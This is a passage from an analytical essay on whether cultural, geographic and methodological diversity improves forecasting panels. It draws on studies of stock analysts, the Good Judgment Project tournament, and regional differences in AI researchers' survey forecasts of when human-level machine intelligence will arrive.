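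One of the study's own results points to this problem. When Merkley and colleagues allowed the value of a cluster to shrink as the number of analysts grew, the separate evidence of diminishing returns to clusters disappeared. But they also reweighted the sample so that companies with high and low diversity had a similar average and spread in the number of analysts. The more diverse groups were still 9% or 14% more accurate, depending on the cutoff between high and low diversity.

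They also checked whether some cultures produce better analysts. The result held when they controlled for which clusters were present, and when they controlled for each individual analyst. It was similar in groups with and without women, and in groups with and without MBA holders.

Taken together, the evidence favours a real but modest benefit. A few percent per cluster is easier to defend than 11%.

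### What a surname records

Most of the diversity in these data is probably among Americans of European descent. Frijns and Garel (2021), in *The effect of cultural distance between an analyst and a CEO*, used different name records to classify the surnames of analysts who cover US companies. Half of the forecasts came from analysts with Irish, British or German names, and about 6% from analysts with East, South-East or South Asian names. Their list includes no country in sub-Saharan Africa. Four analysts named O'Brien, Schmidt, Larsson and Rossi who all grew up in New Jersey would count as four cultural clusters under the ten-cluster scheme.

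Surnames seem to carry some information about how people think. Chen, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Analysts' Cultural Long-Term Orientation and Their Information Production*, scored each analyst on long-term orientation, the tendency to value future results over immediate ones. The score is an average of national scores, weighted by where past immigrants with the same surname came from. For Yamamoto, 99.5% of the weight falls on Japan. In a survey of 200 US residents, the scores of people's ancestral countries correlated with how much they said they plan for the future.

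Chen and colleagues also compared 200 pairs of reports, each pair about the same company. Analysts with high scores used valuation models that project a company's long-term performance in 31.5% of their reports, compared with 20.5% for analysts with low scores. Ancestry was associated with a difference in method, which the surveys of North American social groups usually did not find.

The association between ancestry and long-term forecasting was weaker, though, among analysts who had American-sounding names and American degrees. Among analysts with a LinkedIn profile, 74% had earned their first degree in the United States. Surname studies may therefore underestimate how much a forecaster living in Jakarta or Lagos differs from one in New York, and they can't show whether a larger difference would make a panel more accurate.

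### Better individuals or cancelling errors

According to the 2020 abstract, cultural diversity among Wall Street analysts was associated with better individual forecasts as well as a better consensus. This only partly fits the simplest theory, in which a mixed group's forecasts are no better individually but their errors cancel out.

The diversity prediction theorem helps to separate the two explanations. In the 2017 draft, analysts in more diverse groups disagreed no more than those in other groups, and slightly less in one version of the analysis. Under the theorem, if the forecasts are no further apart, their mean can be more accurate only if the individual forecasts are more accurate. The journal version may have found that errors cancelling out played a larger role. According to Drake, Moon and Warren in *Classifying Forecasts*, it attributed part of the improvement to forecast errors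 that were less closely related.

Individuals could improve by questioning one another's assumptions, as the traders in mixed experimental markets seem to have done. Analysts have commercial reasons to be optimistic, and in the 2017 draft each added cluster was associated with about 20% less upward bias in the consensus. Across 74,135 conference calls in which companies presented their results, each added cluster was also associated with about 4.6% more questions from analysts, and every analyst on the call could hear the answers.

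People can also benefit from a diverse group just by reading its forecasts. Cen, Chang and Dasgupta (2020), in *Do Analysts Learn from Each Other?*, studied this using analysts' office locations. When the analysts covering a company worked in more varied places, their errors were less correlated and the consensus was more accurate. An individual analyst's forecast was also more accurate when the other analysts were more spread out.

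Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to a private estimate and the average of four colleagues' published forecasts. Each of the five estimates has an expected squared error of 100, and the analyst's own error is unrelated to the others'. If the colleagues' errors correlate at 0.5, the analyst's final forecast has an expected squared error of 41. If they correlate at 0.2, it falls to 35 because the colleagues' average is more accurate, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the company.

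To rule out other explanations, Cen and colleagues looked at how an analyst's forecasts changed when coworkers elsewhere moved, joined or left. One such change makes the group more spread out for some companies and less so for others, so a general change in the analyst's skill would not easily explain the results. The effect was stronger for analysts who worked far from the company they were forecasting, which suggests that people with less information of their own rely more on others.

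Panel members who never see each other's answers would not get this benefit, or any gain from questions asked on shared calls. The Wall Street estimates therefore apply better to panels whose members share their forecasts and reasons with each other.

In their 2020 abstract, Merkley and colleagues report that cultural diversity was associated with more varied education and professional interests, and they present this variety as one way that cultural diversity improves forecasts. If so, an organiser might get some of the same benefit by recruiting an engineer, an accountant and a former retail manager from the same city.

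### Mixing styles of forecasting

Drake and colleagues classified analysts' forecasts rather than their backgrounds. They studied about 370,000 revisions that analysts made to their earnings forecasts between 2010 and 2017, just after companies had announced results. They chose 12 of 148 pieces of public information, covering a company's accounts, recent momentum, valuation and the opinions of others. A computer then grouped the revisions by how closely they followed each of the 12.

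Five main types emerged:

- "Quant" forecasts gave more weight to accounts and momentum.
- "Herder" forecasts followed changes in the consensus.
- "Contrarian" forecasts moved against the opinions of others.
- "Independent" forecasts made little use of any of the 12 signals, perhaps because the analysts had private information.
- "Sundry" forecasts showed no clear pattern.

Independent forecasts were the most accurate, and the average error of quant forecasts was nearly twice as large. Even so, mixing types improved the consensus. For a company with seven analysts and three types of forecast, adding an eighth forecast of a new type was associated with an improvement 2.2 times as large as adding one of a type already present. The article's introduction gives a smaller advantage, 44%, but the coefficients in its results imply the larger figure.

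Variety in the type of forecast, unlike cultural diversity in the 2017 draft, was associated with more disagreement as well as more accuracy, which is the expected pattern if errors cancel out. But the comparison isn't an experiment, and companies that attract several kinds of forecast may differ from others in ways that Drake and colleagues could not control for.

Analysts don't have fixed types, so an organiser can't simply recruit one person of each. Among analysts who covered three companies in a quarter, only 6.7% used a single type for all three. About 6% would have done so if the five types had been assigned to forecasts at random, in the proportions found in the sample. An analyst's relative accuracy didn't last either. The analyst's identity explained only 5.6% of the variation in accuracy rankings among analysts covering the same company.

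A forecaster's ancestry is fixed, so it can't explain much about a method that changes from one company to the next. This is a reason to assign different methods to panel members rather than infer their methods from where they come from.

A mix of occupations may also help. In *The Value of Crowdsourcing*, Adebambo and Bliss (2015) studied a crowd of sell-side analysts, analysts who work for investment funds, and private investors. The crowd's consensus was more accurate than the professional consensus 57% of the time, and its accuracy increased with its diversity. This is a modest advantage over the 50% expected by chance, but the crowd included many people who don't publish forecasts for a living.

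### Cultural closeness to the subject

Diversity could also help a panel that forecasts events in many countries. If people make better forecasts about their own country or culture, a mixed panel is more likely to include someone with that advantage on each question.

Frijns and Garel tested whether analysts' forecast errors are related to their cultural distance from the chief executive of the company they cover, using 283,062 forecasts for US companies from 1992 to 2016. They inferred the ancestry of each analyst and chief executive from their surnames and measured how far apart the two ancestral countries are on four scales from the psychologist Geert Hofstede: individualism, acceptance of hierarchy, competitiveness and discomfort with uncertainty. They compared each analyst's error with those of others who forecast the same company in the same year, so that differences in how hard companies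 are to forecast would not distort the result.

Analysts made larger errors when the cultural distance between the two countries was greater. Differences in individualism explained most of this effect, and a shared language or general trust between the countries explained less. But the effect was tiny. An analyst's error was about 1% larger for a fairly distant pair of countries (the 75th percentile of distance) than for a fairly close one (the 25th). In the same data, a forecast made one day earlier had an error about 0.6% larger, so a distant analyst could make up the whole disadvantage by waiting two more days.

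An advantage this small gives an organiser almost no reason to favour the closer forecaster. If two forecasters' errors are unrelated and one's are typically 1% larger, the best weights are about 49.5% for that forecaster and 50.5% for the other.

Frijns and Garel cite two studies by others that suggest how closeness might help. One found that Chinese analysts forecast Chinese companies more accurately than non-Chinese analysts did. In the other, some chief executives sounded more optimistic on conference calls because of their cultural background. Analysts generally responded well to the optimistic tone, but those who shared the executive's ethnic background adjusted their forecasts to allow for it. Knowing how people from a certain background talk about their plans may help a forecaster judge those plans.

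These results are compatible with the benefits of mixed groups, because an analyst who is slightly less accurate than the others can still improve the consensus.

Ancestry does not always affect accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that analysts from long-term-oriented cultures were neither more nor less accurate than other analysts at forecasting earnings one year ahead.

### Being on the spot

Cen and colleagues argue that cultural diversity leads people to interpret the same source differently, while geographic diversity gives them different sources. In the terms used earlier, the first is cognitive diversity and the second is information diversity.

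Local analysts appear to have an advantage. Cen and colleagues cite several studies, including work by Bae, Stulz and Tan, in which analysts who worked nearer to a company's operations made more accurate forecasts. Contacts may explain part of this advantage. Chen, Mayew and Yan (2022), in *Equity analyst social interactions and geographic information transmission*, found that analysts made more accurate forecasts about a company when their office colleagues covered other companies headquartered in the same area. These colleagues helped most when the analyst had little access to the company's managers or when the company's earnings were hard to forecast.

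Local knowledge can also mislead. Gerken and Painter (2023), in *The Value of Differing Points of View*, counted the cars outside retailers' shops in satellite photographs to measure how busy each chain was in each city. Analysts' forecasts reflected how full the car parks near them were, especially when little information about the whole company was available. Jeanette Grider, writing about the research for Saint Louis University, reports that the analysts gave this local information too much weight, since a busy branch in Chicago is only weak evidence of how a national chain is doing.

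Gerken and Painter found that concentrating a company's analysts in fewer places increased the error of their consensus forecast, and they present this as a causal effect. Analysts who all live in Chicago tend to make the same mistake because they see the same local conditions. If they live in ten cities, some see full car parks and others see empty ones, which brings the consensus closer to the national picture.

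This evidence supports geographic spread in a panel more strongly than the surname studies do, because it identifies what people in different places see and why their errors differ. But it supports spread only when the outcome depends on conditions in many places and each forecaster sees only some of them. That is true of national chains and of a question about how many of the world's hospitals use AI, but not of a question about the next model from one laboratory.

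An analyst may forecast better when working in the same office as well-connected colleagues, even though the consensus of analysts from that office gets worse. An organiser who selects panel members one at a time for their accuracy could therefore end up with too many people from the same place.

### From yearly earnings to questions about AI

Earnings forecasts most resemble AI forecasts of regularly published figures, such as a cloud company's revenue or the share of firms that report using AI in an official survey. In both cases, forecasters can start from last year's figure, the answer can turn out higher or lower than they expect, and people in different places or industries have different information. Forecasters have no such starting figure when they predict the year in which machines will do every task better than people.

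The biggest difference from AI forecasting is how far ahead the forecasts look. Merkley and colleagues used forecasts from the last three months of a company's financial year. By then, a company has usually reported its results for two or three of the four quarters, so much of the full-year result is already public. AI panels often forecast five or fifteen years ahead, which allows far more time for events that surprise everyone.

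The only direct evidence on longer horizons comes from Chen and colleagues. Analysts from long-term-oriented cultures forecast earnings two and three years ahead, and long-term growth, more accurately than other analysts, but had no advantage at one year. A cultural difference that does not appear in short-term forecasts could therefore matter in longer ones. But when they tested forecasts four, five, six and seven years ahead separately, Chen and colleagues found no significant difference. The number of forecasts fell from 15,485 at four years to 543 at seven, so they might have missed a real advantage.

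Analysts also get far more practice. They learn every quarter how wrong they were, and can discover which colleagues are worth listening to. Someone who forecasts AI's effect on employment in 2035 gets no such correction, so habits of thought from home or work can persist more easily. Diversity might then help more than it does on Wall Street, or add biases that nobody has had a chance to correct, and the earnings data can't show which.

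Sell-side analysts also have unusual reasons to be optimistic, since their employers want business from the companies they cover, and part of the gain in the 2017 draft came with a reduction in optimism. A panel that pays for accuracy may have less of this bias to remove, though it could still have some if many of its members work for AI companies or own shares in them. In that case, the most useful new member may be someone who doesn't depend on the industry, whatever country they come from.

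## What made forecasters accurate in geopolitical tournaments

Geopolitical forecasting tournaments provide cleaner evidence about what makes people accurate than studies of stock analysts do, because tournament organisers could randomly assign people to different ways of working. Stock analysts choose their employers and often the companies they cover, so it is hard to separate the effect of a mixed group from other factors. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA funded a tournament to find better methods of intelligence forecasting. Five university research groups recruited forecasters and competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, one of the five, won in both of the first two years.

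### How the tournament worked

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes those two years. Participants forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could update their forecasts as often as they liked. The project averaged each person's Brier scores, on the 0-to-2 scale, over days and questions. Because people chose which questions to answer, the researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the same question, so that nobody could look skilled by picking easy ones.

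The project recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Participants needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests. Of those who qualified, 76% were US citizens and 83% were men, and their average age was 36.

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of training or to none. The more effective kind took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see how others' forecasts were distributed, or to join a team that shared information and reasons on a website. In the second year, they moved the top 2% of forecasters (60 people) into five teams of superforecasters.

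These are the average Brier scores in the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last week. Because forecasters were randomly assigned, training and teamwork probably caused the smaller improvements in the other rows. The superforecasters' advantage is harder to explain, because they had both strong records and elite teammates, and the project kept no comparable group of top performers in ordinary teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving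 Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

### Which people were accurate

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, looked for what distinguished the better forecasters among 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts. The analysis left out the elite teams. In the table, a higher correlation means a closer link with accuracy:

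| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Reasoning ability | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

Actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to weigh evidence against one's own view, was weakly linked with accuracy, and two related measures of thinking style had no significant link. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. Reasoning ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness together account for about 10%, and all seven characteristics for about 41%. An organiser who tests applicants in advance will therefore learn much less than one who watches how they work.

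The 0.49 for frequent forecasting partly reflects newer information, since someone who returns to a question in its last week knows more than someone who answered once at the start. When the researchers used only each person's first forecast, the effect of updating disappeared, but the other associations remained strong. The participants also scored well above average on reasoning tests, so ability might matter more in a group with a wider range of scores.

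Practice may make up for some differences in ability. The correlation between accuracy and scores on a pattern-recognition test fell from 0.22 on the first 50 forecasting questions to 0.10 on the last 50.

Even a short record helped predict later accuracy. The researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, when people had answered an average of about 15 of them. The two groups' scores stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years.

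Mellers and colleagues sorted the questions by region, including the eurozone, Latin America and China, and found that people who did well on one region's questions also tended to do well on the others'. This is a reason to recruit good general forecasters rather than one specialist per region. But a forecaster in Shanghai could still beat an equally skilled one in Chicago on questions about China, and the difference would barely show up in a sample that was three-quarters American.

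The researchers did not test this directly. They report participants' citizenship, sex and age to describe the sample, but did not analyse any of the three as a predictor of accuracy.

### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that separates three influences on a forecaster's accuracy. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how much of the relevant evidence a forecaster uses. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, such as the effect of irrelevant news or of using "very likely" to mean 80% one day and 95% the next.

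As in the partial information framework, an event happens if all the evidence for and against it adds up to more than zero. *Z*\* stands for this sum. Each forecaster's reading of the evidence is another number, *Z*, which determines the probability they state. Across many events:

Bias = average of *Z* − average of *Z*\*

Information = covariance of *Z* and *Z*\*

Noise = variance of *Z* − covariance of *Z* and *Z*\*

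Covariance measures how closely two numbers rise and fall together, so noise is the variation in a forecaster's reading that doesn't follow the truth. Researchers cannot separate the three components for a single event, but they can estimate the components' typical sizes from many events.

In an example adapted from Satopää and colleagues, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which is one quarter. Brier scores from here on use the scale from 0 to 1.

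| Forecaster | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss, but thinks the coin lands heads 80% of the time | 80% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.170 |
| Sees the first toss, but mistakes an unrelated toss for the second | 100% if both are heads, otherwise 0% | 0.250 |

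The forecaster in the bottom row has useful information and is right on average, but noise makes their forecasts worse than those of someone with no information.

Averaging affects the three components differently. If ten people each make the mistake in the bottom row, but with different unrelated tosses, their average forecast scores 0.138, almost as good as a forecast without noise. If ten people all believe that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, averaging leaves their score at 0.170. If one unbiased forecaster sees the first toss and another sees the second, their average forecast scores 0.094, better than either alone.

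An organiser can therefore cancel out noise by adding more people from the same city, as long as their random errors are unrelated. A forecaster from another country adds something more only if they have different information, a different bias, or random errors less correlated with those of the other members.

### Where the tournament's gains came from

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project's yes-or-no questions, using forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. The table gives the improvement in the Brier score that the model attributes to each change, and the share of it that came from each component:

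| Comparison | Improvement | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 7% | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| Training people in teams | 12% | 7% | 11% | 82% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 14% | 26% | 14% | 59% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 18% | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Superforecasters compared with trained teams | 33% | 30% | 19% | 51% |
| Superforecasters compared with untrained people working alone | 47% | 32% | 17% | 50% |

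Noise reduction contributed the most to every gain in accuracy. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to reduce bias and had thought superforecasters were unusually good at spotting clues in the news. They now suspect that "discipline may matter more than creativity".

The noise estimates could include systematic errors that the model leaves out. Satopää and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, because the method recovered the right values from simulated data and noise fell in all six comparisons. They are less sure that superforecasters were less biased than trained teams, and put the probability of that at 73%.

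These results describe individual forecasters, but a panel reports a combined forecast. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and some statistical methods also reduce bias and draw out more information. Averaging thirty forecasts already removes most of the unrelated noise. New information, the main thing a foreign member could bring, or a different bias could therefore matter more to the panel than the table suggests.

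Every group except the superforecasters tended to overestimate the chance of a change from the status quo, which happened in about 19% of the questions. It is unknown whether the non-American participants shared this bias. The analysis also went no further than 60 days ahead, so we can't tell from it how much each component matters for a forecast about AI in 2035.

### Choosing a few proven forecasters

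An organiser with a fixed number of seats could ignore background and invite the people with the best records. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) tested a version of this in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* by ranking people on past accuracy and averaging the current estimates of the top few, usually three to six. Their data included about 31,700 estimates from laboratory experiments and 28,000 forecasts of American economic indicators made by professional economists between 1969 and 2009.

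The small crowds consistently beat the person with the best record, and they matched or beat the average of everyone. One reason is that the top-ranked person often doesn't stay on top. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate member of a *Wall Street Journal* panel of about 50 in the second half of 2005. Over the next six months, Sohn ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. A small crowd only has to include some of the better forecasters, and averaging a few people provides most of the benefit of averaging many.

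Selecting the best forecasters improves predictions only if their skill lasts. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, note that a whole crowd is hard to beat where chance plays a large part, as in picking stocks, but that a smart subgroup could do better where some people are demonstrably more skilled. The superforecasters' second-year results suggest that some people are more skilled at geopolitical forecasting, at least on questions that resolve within about a year.

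Choosing people one at a time by accuracy also ignores how similar their errors are. Suppose a hundred forecasters each have an expected squared error of 100 and their errors correlate at 0.5. The average of their forecasts then has an expected squared error of 50.5. Suppose the best five each have an expected squared error of 70. If their errors correlate at 0.6, their average has an expected squared error of 47.6, which is better than the whole group's. If they all use the same method and their errors correlate at 0.8, the figure is 58.8, which is worse. In that case, two or three strong forecasters who work differently might be better choices than the fourth and fifth most accurate, wherever they live.

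### Weighting people by what they add

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, proposed a method that takes this similarity into account. They score the crowd's average forecast with and without each person. That person's contribution is the average difference over the *N* questions they answered:

Contribution = (1/*N*) × Σ (crowd's score with the person − crowd's score without them)

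Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. People with negative contributions get no weight in later forecasts, and the others are weighted in proportion to their contributions.

Suppose four people give an event a 30% chance and a fifth says 80%, which raises the average from 30% to 40%. If the event happens, the crowd's score rises from 51 to 64, a gain of 13 points. If it doesn't, the score falls from 91 to 84, a loss of 7. If such events happen half the time, the fifth person adds 3 points on average, even though their expected Brier score of 0.34 is worse than the others' 0.29. If they had also said 30%, their expected Brier score would have been better, but they would have added nothing to the crowd's score.

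Budescu and Chen tested the method on forecasts of current events by 1,233 volunteers on a public website, and on the European Central Bank panel's forecasts of two economic indicators. It outperformed a plain average in both cases, and on current events it also beat weighting people by their own past accuracy. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied it to the geopolitical tournament. According to slides from the Good Judgment Project, it works best when the crowd contains some expertise, from training or teamwork.

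Volunteers on the website could also report their education, forecasting experience, knowledge of each subject and hours spent reading news. All of these correlated only weakly with their contributions. This suggests that a questionnaire is a poor way to predict who will improve a crowd, though country was not among the characteristics mentioned.

With contribution weighting, forecasters in Nairobi and Jakarta will gain weight without a quota if they know useful things the others don't. But the method can only give weight to people who are already on the panel and have answered enough scored questions. In the test on current events, the researchers calculated weights only for the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions. An organiser choosing the first members of an AI panel has no such record, and if everyone invited comes from the same few places, the weights can't show what people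 from elsewhere would have added.

### The missing comparison

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to training and teams, but it didn't randomize the mix of countries in a team. Its success therefore doesn't show that a mostly American pool was good enough, because nobody tested an equally skilled international pool on the same questions. It also doesn't show that the 24% of participants who weren't US citizens improved the forecasts. Training and teamwork might have different effects in a more international group.

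A less accurate group can still improve a panel, so comparing the average scores of Americans and non-Americans would not show whether mixing them improves forecasts. A national or multilingual tournament could help answer this if it recorded every forecaster's country and people from several countries answered the same questions. Differences in scores between separate national contests could reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as the forecasters' skill.

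The project's data, which Satopää and colleagues say are all public, might allow a first test. In the first year, 1,593 people gave probabilities in the randomly assigned groups, and if the citizenship figures apply to them, about 380 were not US citizens. If the files identify the non-citizens, a researcher could regroup the participants into American and mixed crowds, matched on training, teamwork and early accuracy. The non-Americans would be graduates who had volunteered for an American project, so the test could miss the effect of recruiting people such a project would not reach.

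## How AI researchers' forecasts differ by region

Surveys of AI researchers have compared forecasts by country since 2016, which the Good Judgment Project did not do. They show a stronger link between background and forecasts than most of the experiments on social groups do. Researchers who studied in Asia expect highly advanced AI sooner than those who studied in North America, by more than four decades in the first survey. Adding people from another region could therefore change a panel's forecast considerably, making it either more or less accurate.

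### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

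Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Others estimated the probability that it would exist within certain numbers of years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. For the whole group, the average reached 50% at 45 years after the survey.

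Asian respondents expected it in 30 years, and North Americans in 74. In the two countries with the most respondents, the median was 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Region here means where someone took their first degree, which the researchers used as a substitute for country of origin. Many of the Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia.

In a regression that held respondents' other characteristics constant, the coefficients imply that North Americans expected to wait about 2.9 times as long as Asians, and Europeans about 1.7 times as long. Citations, seniority and gender made no significant difference, so the gap doesn't seem to be due to one region's researchers being more junior or less prominent.

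Researchers' technical specialty mattered much less than their region. In a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, robotics experts gave a median date of 2065 for a similar milestone, and other AI experts gave 2061. The machine-learning researchers' comparable date was 2057.

### Large gaps for some jobs and none for others

Some respondents instead forecast when it would become feasible to automate particular jobs, and then all jobs. These are their median estimates, in years from 2016:

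| Job | Asia | Europe | North America | North America minus Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 |
| All jobs | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 64.4 |

Asians and North Americans gave nearly the same date for the automation of truck driving, but North Americans expected retail automation to take twice as long as Asians did. Europeans gave the latest date for truck driving and the earliest for AI research. Asian-educated researchers expect HLMI much sooner, but that difference alone is a poor guide to some of the gaps for specific jobs.

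The numbers are imprecise because few people answered this part of the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports 97 responses to the question about all jobs. If the regions were represented as in the full sample, about 30 came from people educated in Asia and 25 from people educated in North America. A few unusual answers could have changed any of the smaller gaps between regions.

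In a later survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found no significant correlation between when people expected human-level AI and when they expected nearer milestones, such as a machine that writes a bestselling novel. Forecasters from different regions could therefore disagree about when human-level AI will arrive but agree about what AI systems will do next year.

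### Three later surveys

Researchers repeated the survey in 2019, 2022 and 2023, with some changes:

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Forecasts by people educated in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 30 years, compared with 74 for North America |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | About 38% shorter than North Americans' |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | Significantly earlier than North Americans' |
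| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 11 years earlier than all other regions combined |

The 2019 survey used an easier definition. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, rather than every task, better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that this and other wording changes make much of the 2019 data hard to compare with data from the surveys before and after it.

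Zhang and colleagues describe the Asian-educated group's timelines in 2019 as 49% shorter than the North Americans', but this seems to treat a coefficient on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. The coefficient in their table (−0.47) converts to timelines about 38% shorter, or 37 years where a North American would say 60. Zhang and colleagues also ask anyone citing these results to mention that none would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The 2019 survey alone is therefore weak evidence of a regional gap.

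The other three surveys provide more of the evidence for a lasting gap. Grace and colleagues, who published the 2022 and 2023 results together in October 2025, report that in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, people educated in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people educated in North America. The 2023 survey was by far the largest, with HLMI forecasts from 624 people educated in Asia, 499 in Europe and 414 in North America.

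The 11-year gap in 2023 is between Asia and everyone else, including Europeans, so it doesn't show how far the original 44-year gap between Asia and North America has shrunk. An 11-year gap is still large for a survey whose overall forecast was only 24 years out.

By 2023, the whole sample's forecast had moved to 2047, almost exactly the date the Asian-educated group had given in 2016. This doesn't show that the group was right, because the 2023 date is also a forecast.

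### Averaging 30 and 74 years

The two regions in the 2016 survey gave very different forecasts, unlike most of the social groups that De Oliveira Chen and Nisbett studied. Those forecasts bracket the truth only if high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives between the two predicted dates.

Suppose an organiser averages the two regions' forecasts of 30 and 74 years, which gives 52. The table shows the error in years for four possible arrival times, counted from 2016:

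| HLMI arrives after | Error of Asian forecast | Error of North American forecast | Average of the two errors | Error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10 | 54 | 32 | 32 |
| 40 years | 10 | 34 | 22 | 12 |
| 50 years | 20 | 24 | 22 | 2 |
| 80 years | 50 | 6 | 28 | 28 |

If HLMI takes 40 years, one region's forecast is too early and the other's is too late, so the midpoint is off by 12 years, while the two forecasts are off by an average of 22. If it takes 20 years, both forecasts are too late, and the midpoint's error equals the average of their errors. The midpoint's squared error is still lower than the average of the two regions' squared errors (1,024 compared with 1,508), but the Asian group's squared error is only 100.

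Even if HLMI arrives 40 years after the survey, the Asian forecast alone would be slightly more accurate than the midpoint of the two regions' forecasts. The midpoint is more accurate than both only if HLMI arrives between 41 and 63 years after the survey, from 2057 to 2079. Mixing the regions therefore mainly protects against choosing the less accurate one, which is useful when nobody knows which one that is.

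The researchers averaged probability curves rather than dates, which also affects the combined forecast. Suppose each region believes that HLMI has the same chance of arriving in every year that it hasn't yet arrived, with a 50% chance by year 30 for one region and by year 74 for the other. The average of the two curves reaches 50% after about 46 years, six years before the midpoint of the two dates, because the earlier curve climbs quickly in the first few decades while the later one rises slowly.

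### Different information

People educated in Asia might know things about AI that people educated in North America don't, for example from Chinese-language news or former classmates at Asian technology companies. If so, a mixed panel would combine more evidence, and the regional gap in forecasts would be a good reason to recruit from both places.

But most of these researchers probably work in the same places. In the 2019 survey, 39% of respondents had taken their first degree in Asia, but only 12% worked there. More than two-thirds of the Asian-educated group must therefore have worked elsewhere, even if everyone who worked in Asia had also studied there. North America employed 54% of respondents, twice the share who had studied there. All respondents had published at the same conferences, so they had access to much of the same technical evidence.

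A better test would compare people educated in Asia who stayed there with those who moved to North America. If local information causes the gap, those who moved should give later dates, closer to those of their North American colleagues. If they give the same dates as those who stayed, habits or beliefs formed earlier are a more likely cause. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people who emigrate may already differ from those who don't. Grace and colleagues have made their anonymised data public, but the comparison would be possible only if the data include where people work.

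The truck-driver forecasts fit the idea that shared information reduces disagreement. Self-driving vehicles were on test roads in 2016, and researchers everywhere could follow their progress, but nobody had direct evidence about a machine that could do everything. The retail forecasts fit the idea less well, because people educated in Asia expected automation in about ten years and North Americans in about twenty.

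### Optimism about technology

General optimism about technology could also lead people to expect AI sooner. The 2023 survey provides some evidence for this. People educated in Asia gave a median probability of 15% that the long-run effects of HLMI would be "extremely good", compared with 10% for North Americans. They gave 30% to a good outcome, compared with 25%, and 10% to a bad one, compared with 15%. Both groups gave 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome.

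Researchers educated in Asia, the more optimistic group, also gave a higher probability of human extinction. In a separate set of questions on the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in North America or Europe. Anyone who attributes the regional differences to optimism alone would have to explain this result.

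People educated in Asia may instead expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad. Someone who thinks machines will soon outperform people at everything has reason to expect both great benefits and great dangers. This explanation would fit their early dates and the higher probabilities they give to both very good outcomes and extinction, although nobody has tested it directly.

The job forecasts are also evidence against uniform optimism. If people educated in Asia expected all technology to arrive in less than half the time, they would have forecast automated truck driving much earlier than North Americans did, but they didn't. Surveys of public attitudes can't resolve this, because researchers who publish at international conferences, often after moving abroad, may not share the views of the public where they grew up.

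### Language and misread questions

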